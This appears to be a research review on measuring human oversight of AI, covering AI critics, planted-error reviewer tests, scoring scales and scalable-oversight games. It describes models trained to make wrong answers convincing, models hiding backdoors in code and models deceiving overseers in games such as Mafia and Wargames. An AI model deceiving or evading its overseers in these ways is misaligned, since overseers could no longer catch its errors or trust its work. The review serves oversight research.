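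There are two reasons to think 44% is too high for ordinary work. First, the experts formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's, which most people who use an AI assistant don't do. Second, the researchers left out any planted error that required knowledge from outside the video to detect. One real error of that kind was in a biology video, which placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation, while the AI flagged it.

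After seeing an AI's reasoning and verdict, the DeepMind fact-checkers did worse than chance on the cases it got wrong. The EduPanel experts may have resisted bad advice better because they had already committed to an answer, although the tasks and participants also differed.

McAleese and colleagues' experiment was closer to everyday oversight because reviewers looked for errors in the work itself and got their advice from AI. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did alone. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and partly to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

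The critics also invented bugs and complained about trivial details more than people did. A critic that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one. When the researchers adjusted how many problems CriticGPT listed, the number of bugs it caught and the number of false claims it made rose or fell together, much as hits and false alarms do when the threshold moves in signal detection.

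Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and made fewer false claims than a critic of similar thoroughness. In signal detection terms, people and AI together were better at telling real bugs from imaginary ones, and did not just flag more. The contractors mostly deleted some of the AI's comments and kept the rest, and less often added their own, so they were more useful for filtering out false alarms than for finding what the AI had missed.

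OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. This widely quoted figure is a win rate, not the percentage of bugs caught with CriticGPT's help. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference between the two groups.

The other result concerns answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. Second raters marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases when they saw a critique by CriticGPT, and in 6% when they had no critique. But the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, and nothing suggests that the 6% was restricted in this way. There was also no independent answer key, so the raters may sometimes have accepted a false criticism.

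### Errors that training makes convincing

Training can change the errors a model naturally makes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from an automatic stand-in for human raters, and the model may learn to produce wrong answers that look right.

Wen and colleagues tested this with two small language models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered two-option reading questions and argued for its choices, and the other wrote programs. They trained one version of the first model on people's ratings of answers to similar questions and another on general user preferences from a public website. They rewarded the second model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because they had seen that people check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge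 each program.

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but people approved many more of their wrong outputs:

| Wrong outputs that people approved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures are miss rates, although Wen and colleagues call them false-positive rates because they treat approval as the positive result. They come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the rise. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, because judges used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

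The kind of error had changed. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory. Afterwards they were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones more often passed the judges' own tests.

The programming result is the less surprising one because the researchers built the reward to imitate how people check code. When they rewarded correctness instead, people approved far fewer of the wrong outputs. The models are very small by current standards, and the judges had no AI help. The study therefore shows that this kind of training can make errors harder to catch, but not how large the effect is in today's systems.

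It also gives a reason to doubt that planted errors represent a model's natural mistakes. Training that rewards looking right may have filtered out the model's more obvious mistakes, but errors inserted by a contractor have not gone through that filter.

### Planted errors in tests of AI reviewers

In 2026 several groups planted errors in scientific papers to measure how many of the errors AI reviewers would catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve systems, the most of any of these studies. Ebadian and colleagues instead had a model compare two descriptions of a machine-learning experiment that were identical except for one planted flaw.

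| | Material | Best result | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 errors in 10 psychology papers | 71% caught | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Errors in 24 papers from eight fields | 71.6% caught | Not measured on these papers |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers | 70.6% caught | Below 9% of flags for most systems |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 errors in 15 machine-learning papers | 81.1% caught | Below 10% of flags for most systems |
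| Ebadian and colleagues | 1,858 pairs of experiment designs | About 78–79% of pairs right | Does not apply |

The similar scores are partly a coincidence, because each group chose how hard its errors would be to find. Differences within a study are more informative. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, the catch rates of three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points when given the same one-sentence request to review a paper. Detailed instructions raised one AI agent's catch rate on the astrophysics papers from 28.8% to 61.0%, with the same model and tools. A catch rate therefore depends on the whole set-up, and a person who types a short request into a chat window may get much less help than the best result suggests.

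Different systems also catch different errors. In Litvak's study the best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but all of them together caught 93. Nguyen and colleagues raised the catch rate from 71.6% to 83.3% by pooling six models. Pooling never lowers the catch rate, but it also combines every system's false alarms. The best single system in Litvak's study made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper. About seven per paper matched planted errors. The eleven systems on Litvak's list made 3,641 comments in total, including duplicates.

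Many of those comments may have been correct, since the papers surely had problems of their own. Litvak did not check them, so there is no way to calculate d′ or tell whether the systems that caught more errors were more discerning or just commented more. In general, the systems that caught more errors also commented more.

The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance, and another that they had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked. The systems did catch some omissions, but these are probably harder to detect than inserted mistakes. An inserted mistake usually conflicts with something else in the paper, while a reviewer can notice a missing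 statement only by expecting it to be there.

Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false positives by running the reviewers on copies of the papers without planted errors. Their reviewer Skepthical, which scored best on astrophysics, raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered papers, and AI judges considered only 2.8% of them clearly false. The judges classed the rest as real problems or as ambiguous, so the unaltered papers apparently had problems of their own. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. The judges rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, excluding flags from the two weakest systems.

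These percentages are shares of the flags raised. A false-alarm rate is the share of sound items flagged, which is hard to calculate for a free-form review because nobody can count the sound items in a paper. AI systems did nearly all the scoring. For mathematics, the checker was a component of Skepthical itself, and a person checked the scoring of catches on only one paper.

User reactions suggest that false alarms are a practical problem. Nguyen and colleagues put a reviewer online and showed people 27,587 comments, which received 407 upvotes and 283 downvotes. About 71% of the downvoted comments were false alarms, trivial complaints or unreasonable requests for detail. People voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so nobody knows how useful the others were.

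Every model did worse, by 4 to 19 points, when Ebadian and colleagues had it score each design separately instead of comparing two. Claude Opus 5, one of the two best models, gave the sound design the higher score 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In ordinary work, an overseer rarely has a sound version to compare with, so the results from separate scoring are more relevant.

Telling the models that one of the designs contained a flaw made them more accurate on a harder subset of the pairs. Tests of human reviewers could inflate accuracy in the same way, since participants who expect planted errors may look harder than people doing routine work.

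The models in that study often described the flaw correctly but still chose the flawed design, for instance because the questionable step was standard practice. An AI reviewer can therefore help people even when its own verdict is wrong, if it shows them the problem and leaves the decision to them.

### From an AI's comments to a person's decision

None of these four studies had people look for the same planted errors with and without AI. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments with published human reviews. The two often addressed different things, and people raised more concerns about novelty and scope. But those papers had no planted errors, so the comparison doesn't show whether people or AI catch more errors. Ebadian and colleagues had graduate-level reviewers check whether the planted flaws were real, and estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid. These reviewers knew that each pair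 contained a tampered design and saw the differences highlighted, so their work doesn't measure how well people find flaws unaided.

What a person catches with an AI's help depends on three quantities:

assisted hit rate = m × a + (1 − m) × h.

Here m is the share of errors that the AI flags, a is the share of those flags that the person accepts, and h is the share of the errors missed by the AI that the person finds alone. The tests of AI reviewers measure only m. With m at 71%, and invented values of 80% for a and 20% for h, the person catches about 63% of the errors, fewer than the AI flagged. If a were 95%, the person would catch about 73%. Someone with 51 comments to get through may well dismiss a few correct ones along with the false alarms, and how many they dismiss could matter more than a difference of a few points in m between AI reviewers.

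The value of h matters most for errors the AI systematically misses, such as the seven omissions. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statements, which is plausible, but no person reviewed those papers. Reading a long AI report could also lower h if people assume that passages without comments are fine. To find out, an experimenter would have to run all three arms on the same papers and include unaltered copies to measure false alarms.

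## Putting the overseer and the model on one scale

Subtracting one accuracy or catch rate from another gives a gap in percentage points. That works for counting mistakes, but it is a poor way to compare a gap on hard material with a gap on easy material. Improving from 50% to 60% accuracy reduces mistakes per hundred from 50 to 40, which is a fifth fewer. Improving from 88% to 98% is also a ten-point gain, but it reduces mistakes from 12 to two, which is five-sixths fewer.

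Odds show the difference. The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies them by 1.5 (from 1 to 1.5), while going from 88% to 98% multiplies them by 6.7 (from 7.3 to 49). Statisticians usually take the logarithm, so that equal multiplications become equal distances:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

On this scale the first improvement is 0.41 and the second is 1.90.

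The choice of scale can reverse a finding. In the experiment with hotel reviews and bird images, AI assistance raised accuracy by 14 percentage points on the reviews (55% to 69%) and by nine on the birds (81% to 90%). But it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.8 on the reviews and 2.1 on the birds, so the gain in log-odds was larger on the birds.

The choice of scale can also reverse a trend. Suppose assisted people improve from 50% to 88% accuracy while the model improves from 60% to 95%. The judgment gap shrinks from ten percentage points to seven, but in log-odds it more than doubles, from 0.41 to 0.95, because the model used to make four mistakes for every five that people made and now makes five for every twelve. Two scores that both approach 100% must converge in percentage points, so a shrinking gap near the top is weak evidence that overseers are catching up.

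Percentage points are still the better unit for an organization that bears the consequences of mistakes, such as a hospital. Log-odds are also unstable near 0% and 100%. On a test of 100 questions, 98 and 99 correct answers differ by one question, but in log-odds that difference is as large as the one between 50% and 67%.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A score also depends on the test. Someone who scores 80% may be good at the task or may have had easy questions, and as *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (2021) points out, classical test theory has no clear way to tell these apart. Item response theory, a standard tool in educational testing, addresses this by estimating each test taker's ability and each item's difficulty together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a test taker with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly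 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

which means that the log-odds of a correct answer are θ − b. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%, and two units higher, 88%. To fit the model, a researcher makes a table with a row for each test taker and a column for each item, marks every answer right or wrong, and has a computer find the abilities and difficulties that best explain the pattern. More flexible versions also estimate how sharply each item separates strong test takers from weak ones.

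The test taker can be a person or an AI system, and the task can be judging someone else's work. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies the theory to language models that grade students' short answers. Each item is a student's response, and its difficulty is how hard it is to grade correctly. An overseer who judges a model's outputs has much the same task as those graders.

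When two test takers answer the same item, its difficulty cancels out, so the difference in their log-odds of answering correctly equals the difference in their abilities. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses this to compare how well language models answer the same questions in different languages. It assumes that translation leaves a question's difficulty unchanged, and gives each model a separate ability in each language. The same design could measure assistance by giving each item one difficulty and each person two abilities, one with AI help and one without. The assistance gain would be the person's assisted ability minus their unassisted ability, and the judgment gap would be the model's ability minus the person's assisted ability.

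That requires individual answers, because the cancellation doesn't work on averages. Suppose half the items have difficulty −2 and half difficulty 2. A test taker with ability 0 gets 88% of the easy items and 12% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. One with ability 1 gets 95% and 27%, or 61% overall. Converting 50% and 61% into log-odds gives a difference of 0.45, less than half the true difference of 1. The conversions above, which start from published averages, may understate differences in ability for the same reason.

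As with plain accuracies, all three arms need the same items, so an experimenter could give each person half of them with help and half without, and swap the halves for the next person. The items should vary in difficulty, because an item that everyone gets right doesn't show who is better. If the items have only two options, the fitted curve needs a floor at 50%. The Rasch model assumes that the chance of success on a very hard item is close to zero, but someone guessing between two options is right about half the time.

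The resulting scale has no natural zero, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) calls the choice of scale for such a hidden quantity arbitrary. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) adds that all the estimates may change when the test takers or the items change. A gap of 1.2 in one study therefore can't be compared with a gap of 0.8 in another unless the studies share enough items or test takers to link their scales.

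### Whether people and models find the same items hard

A common scale makes sense only if items that are hard for people are also hard for models. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) describes the general condition, parameter invariance, which means that the estimates stay stable when different groups supply the answers. A researcher can test it by estimating item difficulties separately from people's answers and models' answers, then checking whether the two sets of estimates agree.

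*Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) made this comparison on questions grouped by the linguistic skill they tested. On questions about quantifiers (words like "all" and "some"), the difficulties estimated from transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, had a correlation of 0.61 with those estimated from people, which leaves more than 60% of the variation unexplained. Agreement varied by skill, and on some other skills an older type of model matched people better. The models tested are far weaker than current ones, so the 0.61 figure is out of date, but any study that puts people and models on one scale should run the same check.

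Assistance can also change which items are hard. When the DeepMind fact-checking raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their log-odds of being right rose by about 0.9 on sentences where the AI was right and fell by about 0.7 where it was wrong. A single "assisted ability" would average a large benefit and a large harm into a small gain. Estimating two assisted abilities, one for items the AI gets right and one for items it gets wrong, would be more informative.

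Fitting a single ability is also misleading for an overseer who approves everything. The Rasch model will treat the flawed outputs as difficult items, even though the overseer never checked anything. The hit and false-alarm rates reveal this, so a researcher still needs to report them.

### Elo ratings

In a test, an item's difficulty is fixed. In oversight, the difficulty may come from an AI system that is trying to get something past the overseer, which makes oversight more like a game between two players. Chess has long used a rating system for this, named after its inventor, Arpad Elo. Players gain or lose points according to whom they beat, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result:

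weaker side's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

| Rating gap | Weaker side's chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9.1% |
| 800 | 1.0% |

The Elo curve is the Rasch curve with an opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty, but it uses a different unit. Each 400-point increase in the rating gap multiplies the stronger side's odds by ten, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points.

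An Elo gap between an overseer and a model measures how well they do in a contest where one tries to defeat the other, which is different from the gap in their judgment. A model could be far better than people at answering questions but bad at deceiving them.

### Oversight as a contest

Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings to estimate how oversight changes as the overseer and the model it oversees become more capable. They had language models play four games, with each model playing the overseer in some rounds and the opponent in others. From the results they calculated two task ratings per model, one for each role, and compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

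They expected the relationship to have three phases. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so getting slightly smarter doesn't help. Above that level, its task rating rises in a straight line. Eventually it plays as well as anyone can, and the line becomes flat again. In symbols, with g for general ability, the task rating is

- E₁ if g is below g₁,
- E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂,
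- E₂ if g is above g₂.

The slope α is the number of task points that a model gains for each general point.

Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game in which two players take turns raising a total by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, then 6, 11 and 16. The weakest models couldn't play properly, models in the middle range played steadily better as their ability rose, and further ability made no difference once models had found the winning strategy. The four oversight games didn't necessarily show all three phases, and the researchers used a simpler line where the data didn't support a plateau.

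In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly their enemy. In Debate, a judge decides between two models that argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program. In Wargames, the overseer tries to contain an AI system in a simulated crisis, while a third model narrates and decides who won. Engels and colleagues describe the slopes in words and graphs but don't give their numerical values.

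| | Overseer's slope | Opponent's slope | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Steeper | Positive | 13.5% |
| Debate | Positive | About flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Positive | Steeper | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Positive | About flat | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. A random player in the other games would almost never win, so debate's much higher figure doesn't show that it works best. The judges improved on three sets of questions, but on a fourth both judges and debaters changed little.

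In Backdoor Code, the opponent's slope is steeper than the overseer's, although the overseers started with higher ratings. Stronger opponents won more often because more of their hidden faults worked. Their working faults were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker opponents. The opponent's line could therefore flatten once nearly all the faults work, unless models also get better at hiding them.

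The percentages are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377 and no two were 400 points apart. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The estimates also assume that neither side reaches its upper plateau. Finally, the researchers told the models to behave deceptively, and a model that learned deception in training may behave differently.

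### Why the slopes matter

Wargames has the lowest success rate even though its slopes favour the overseer. The slopes describe what happens when both sides improve, while the success rate at a given moment also depends on how far apart the two sides already are.

Suppose an overseer is 400 points behind a model on the task and so has a 9.1% chance. Both then gain 100 points of general ability. If the overseer's slope is 0.5 and the model's is 1, the overseer gains 50 task points and the model gains 100. The task gap grows to 450 points and the overseer's chance falls to 7.0%, although the gap in general ability has not changed. With the slopes reversed, the task gap would shrink to 350 points and the overseer's chance would rise to 11.8%.

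So it isn't enough for the overseer to keep up in general ability. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) tracks how differences in performance change as models grow, and similarly separates the initial gap from the rate of improvement. It concludes that scaling raises performance overall but "is not a universal equalizer".

### Chains of overseers

The success rates in the table are for nested oversight, not a single contest. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For each game, Engels and colleagues calculated the number of steps that gave the best chance of reaching the target model, and reported that chance.

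Adding intermediate oversight steps can raise or lower the chance that oversight succeeds. Take a model that is 400 general points above its overseer, in a game where both slopes are 1. Suppose first that the game favours overseers, giving an overseer a 400-point lead on the task against an opponent of equal general ability. The model's extra ability cancels this lead, so the overseer has a 50% chance of winning a direct contest. Adding a model halfway between them in general ability creates two contests, and the overseer in each has a 200-point lead. The overseeing side wins each contest with a probability of 76%, and both with a probability of 58%.

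Suppose the game favours neither side. The overseer wins the direct contest 9.1% of the time. Adding an intermediate model lowers the chance of successful oversight to 5.8%, because oversight then requires two wins, each with a 24% chance.

This calculation treats the steps as independent. But if the first overseer misses a certain kind of deception, the second may miss it too, and an untrustworthy model that passes the first check will then be in charge of the next one. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors accumulate or cancel. Even if the steps are independent, their online summary of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* puts the chance of success near zero once the general gap reaches about 1,000 points, except in Debate, where the judge can always guess.

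### The fraction of the gap recovered

In a related line of research, a weaker model trains a stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model could learn more from a weak supervisor than the supervisor itself knew. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
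2. Have the supervisor label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.

The "performance gap recovered" (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the large model covers without correct answers:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score).

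A PGR of 0% means the large model does no better than its supervisor, and 100% means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the large model's performance.

PGR can stay steady while the shortfall grows. In the invented case below, the supervisor stays the same and the large model improves.

| | First large model | Later large model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 60% | 60% |
| Trained on the supervisor's labels | 70% | 78% |
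| Ceiling | 80% | 96% |
| PGR | 50% | 50% |
| Shortfall from the ceiling | 10 points | 18 points |

The shortfall is (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − weak score), so at a constant PGR, it grows in proportion to the distance between supervisor and ceiling. To keep the shortfall at ten points, the PGR would have to rise from 50% to 72%.

But in *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), the PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got further behind the strong model, which would make the shortfall grow faster than in the example. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive theoretical limits on the strong model's error and identify the supervisor's own error as one of the main causes. They also warn that training too hard on the supervisor's labels can make the strong model rely on them too much.

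A high PGR doesn't mean that the supervisor judges well. Burns and colleagues improved results on most of their datasets by rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own predictions. This raises the PGR by making the model depend less on its supervisor, whose judgment doesn't change. It would be useful for training a model that already tends towards the right answer, but it wouldn't help a person find out whether the model has that tendency.

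A similar fraction for assistance would be (A − H) / (M − H), but it can be misleading or undefined when the human and model scores are close. For the hotel reviews it is 78%. For the bird images it is −113%, even though people with AI did better there than either did alone. On MMLU in the 2022 sandwiching experiment, people and the model both scored 57.2% alone, so the denominator is zero.

### Where people belong on the scale

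Both lines of research use a weaker model as a stand-in for a human overseer. This makes experiments cheap and lets researchers vary the overseer's ability in a way they can't with people. But people don't have Chatbot Arena ratings. Anyone who says that human overseers will be 400 points below some future model has to assume a rating for people, and also that their oversight ability rises with general ability at the same rate as models' does.

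There are signs that a person and a model with the same general rating would not have the same rating on a given task. Engels and colleagues note that the faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to humans, although the models that were supposed to find them missed many. A person would presumably have a higher task rating in that game than a model with the same general rating. Debate may favor models instead. More capable model judges generally benefited more from it, but the human raters in the DeepMind study did worse with a debate than with any other form of assistance. People's strengths also vary by domain, so they may not have one general rating at all.

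People also don't gain 100 general points with each new generation of models. If the model in the earlier example gains 100 task points and an unaided person gains none, the gap grows from 400 to 500 points and the person's chance falls from 9.1% to 5.3%. Assistance would have to add another 100 task points each generation to keep the chance at 9.1%.

Models may be a reasonable stand-in for overseers who mostly accept an AI adviser's recommendations. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with web research, people scored within two points of the model. If their errors were largely the model's errors, a curve fitted to models might describe those people fairly well. It would be less accurate for experts who overrule the adviser for good reasons, and those are the people a company would most want to check its systems.

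The obvious test is to have people play the overseer's part against the same models, with and without AI help. This would give them two task ratings, the counterparts of H and A, without assuming a general rating. It wouldn't take a huge number of games. If people won about half of 100 independent games against an opponent with a known rating, their rating would be uncertain by roughly 70 points in either direction. If they won only ten, it would be uncertain by a little over 110. To predict how people would do against a future model, we would still have to assume that the model's task rating follows the line fitted to today's models and that people's own ratings change in a known way.

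## Trends across model generations

Finding out whether people are keeping up with AI requires testing them more than once. By the second test, both the assistant and the model whose work people are judging will usually be newer. If people's accuracy has fallen, the assistant may have become less useful, or the outputs may have become harder to judge.

An experimenter can separate these explanations by testing both generations of assistant on the outputs of both generations of model. Here is an invented example.

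| Share of outputs that people judge correctly | Old outputs | New outputs |
|---|---|---|
| With the old assistant | 80% | 65% |
| With the new assistant | 88% | 74% |

People judge more accurately with the new assistant than with the old one, by 8 points on the old outputs and 9 on the new ones. But the new outputs are harder to judge, which lowers accuracy by 15 points with the old assistant and 14 with the new one. In practice, people use each assistant on outputs from its own generation, so anyone who tracks only their accuracy will see it fall from 80% to 74% and may blame the new assistant. To keep accuracy at 80%, the new assistant would have had to improve on the old one by 15 points on the new outputs instead of 9.

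The two models should do the same tasks, because people tend to give better models harder work, which can itself lower accuracy. The two sets of outputs should also contain the same share of flawed outputs, since that share determines the score of someone who approves everything. A row with no assistant would add unaided accuracy to the table. Testing each assistant alone on each set would add model accuracy, which is needed to calculate the judgment gap.

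It's best to run all four combinations at the same time and assign people to them at random. If the old assistant's developer has withdrawn it, an experimenter can still use saved outputs but can't get the old assistant's advice on new ones. The other three combinations are still enough to explain the fall in the example. Switching to the new assistant on old outputs adds 8 points, and then switching to new outputs with the same assistant takes away 14.

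Such an experiment is feasible, since about 330 independent judgments per combination would give an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point benefit. Testing whether the assistant helps more on new outputs (9 points versus 8) would take over 50,000 judgments per combination.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) used the crossed design with models as the judges, pairing 15 models that wrote solutions with 15 that checked them. The checkers accepted most correct solutions regardless of which model wrote them, but they were worse at rejecting wrong solutions from stronger models. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other errors that were easy to spot.

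*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested how well each of three generations of models could distinguish human writing from texts written by each of three generations of models. Texts from the newest generation were the hardest to detect, but the newest detectors missed 13.4% of them, while the middle generation of detectors missed between 39.6% and 48.1% of machine-written texts. In this study, detection improved faster than the texts became harder to detect. There seems to be no published experiment with human judges that varies the generation of both the writing model and the detecting model.

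### What can look like a trend

Without a crossed design, people usually compare an old result with a new one, and the two can differ in many ways besides the models used. Raters may have had practice, which made assistance look useless in the last wave of the DeepMind fact-checking study. People who have worked with an assistant for a year may also have lost some unaided skill, which would make the gain from assistance look larger.

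The raters may also differ between model generations. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) collects studies of how well people recognise machine-written text. Evaluators were right about 67% of the time on product reviews written by models from before 2019, but only 50% of the time on stories, news articles and recipes by GPT-3. Better models may well have caused the drop, but the texts and the evaluators also changed, and accuracy varies a lot between individual evaluators, especially between experts and laypeople.

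Accuracy that stays flat across generations can also be hard to interpret. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, people distinguished real images from the output of recent image generators with 63.7% accuracy, about the same as in earlier studies of weaker generators. One suggested explanation is that people are becoming better or more careful at spotting anomalies. However, the images showed landscapes, buildings and interiors, while most earlier studies used faces and bodies, so these images may have been easier to judge. In an experiment by Bozkir and colleagues that used only faces, described in the review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, people were better at telling real faces from older generators' output than from newer generators' output.

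Test items can become too easy, and as scores approach 100%, the percentage-point gap between human and AI scores shrinks whether or not people are catching up. Replacing the easy items fixes this but prevents comparison with earlier results, unless the new test includes some of the old ones.

The interface can also change. If the new assistant comes with a search function or a clearer layout, a better result may have little to do with the model. Experimenters can avoid this by testing both models with the same interface, although that may limit a new model designed to use tools.

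Finally, many studies use a model to judge the answers, and the judge may come from the same developer as one of the models under test. A judge that shares a model's habits may overrate its answers, and this bias may grow with each new generation. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of AI reviewers, acknowledges this problem because its judge belonged to the same model family as one of the two reviewers. The audit hid from the judge who wrote each review, treated both reviewers alike and had people validate the judgments. These steps reduce the risk but don't remove it, because a model may favour a familiar style even when authorship is hidden.

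### Physicians and successive models

Medicine has an unusually long series of results. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). For each case, they proposed three diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and suggested next steps. All the physicians could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

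The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated assistance gain of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the judgment gap between it and the assisted group was about 16 points. These scores measure the quality of answers rather than the share that were correct, but the same subtraction applies.

It isn't clear why GPT-4 helped the physicians so little when it outscored them on its own. The researchers had refined the prompt for the GPT-4-alone arm over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own, so some of the gap may come from prompting. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial didn't test any of the proposed explanations, such as physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a follow-up trial that gave physicians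 a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis. Since the underlying model was still GPT-4, a better result there would suggest that the interface made the difference.

Physicians gained more from GPT-4 in another trial, in which 92 of them decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

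*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) later tested o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, on the cases from both trials and compared its scores with the earlier ones.

| Median score | Diagnosis cases | Management cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 74% | 34% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
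| o1-preview alone | 97% | 86% |

The journal version, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026), raises the 86% to 89%.

The diagnosis cases provide little evidence of how much progress was made between the two models. A score of 92% left little room for improvement, and with only six cases, the estimated difference of 4.4 points has an interval from −19 to 28. On the management cases, the model's score roughly doubled.

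The 45-point difference on the management cases is between o1-preview's score and that of physicians who used GPT-4, so it doesn't show that the judgment gap grew from 1 point to 45. Physicians using o1-preview would have scored 86% and closed the gap if they had copied its answers, but the gap would have been very large if they had used it as unsuccessfully as the diagnosis group used GPT-4. Brodeur and colleagues didn't test physicians with o1-preview, and they recommend studying how physicians and models work together.

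OpenAI's HealthBench included physicians working with successive models. It consists of 5,000 realistic medical conversations, each with physician-written criteria for a good answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians improved the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, while physicians who wrote answers without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from two newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored the physicians.

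This suggests that the physicians improved the older model's answers but had little to add to the newer model's. The comparison is close to what a study of trends needs, because the task stayed the same while the model improved. But the physicians' starting text and the standard for comparison came from the same generation of models, so the result is like the move from 80% to 74% in the invented table, with the other two combinations missing. Even when a model outscores physicians, they might still be able to correct some of its remaining mistakes.

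The scoring also has problems. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and was one of the two winning models. OpenAI found that it agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, which is reassuring about its general quality as a grader. But the agreement rate doesn't show whether its disagreements are random or consistently favour a particular style. To rule out a bias towards OpenAI's models, one would have to compare the grader's errors on those models' answers with its errors on physicians' answers. OpenAI also acknowledges that physicians don't normally write chat-style replies to patients, so the test may suit the models' strengths.

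In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers work that clinicians do with AI, such as consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports these scores:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
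| Physicians with web access and unlimited time | 43.7 |

No group of physicians had AI help, so the comparison measures model accuracy minus unaided accuracy (M − H), which is 15.3 points for the clinicians' product and 4.4 for the base model. It can't show whether a physician who uses the product would score above or below 59.0.

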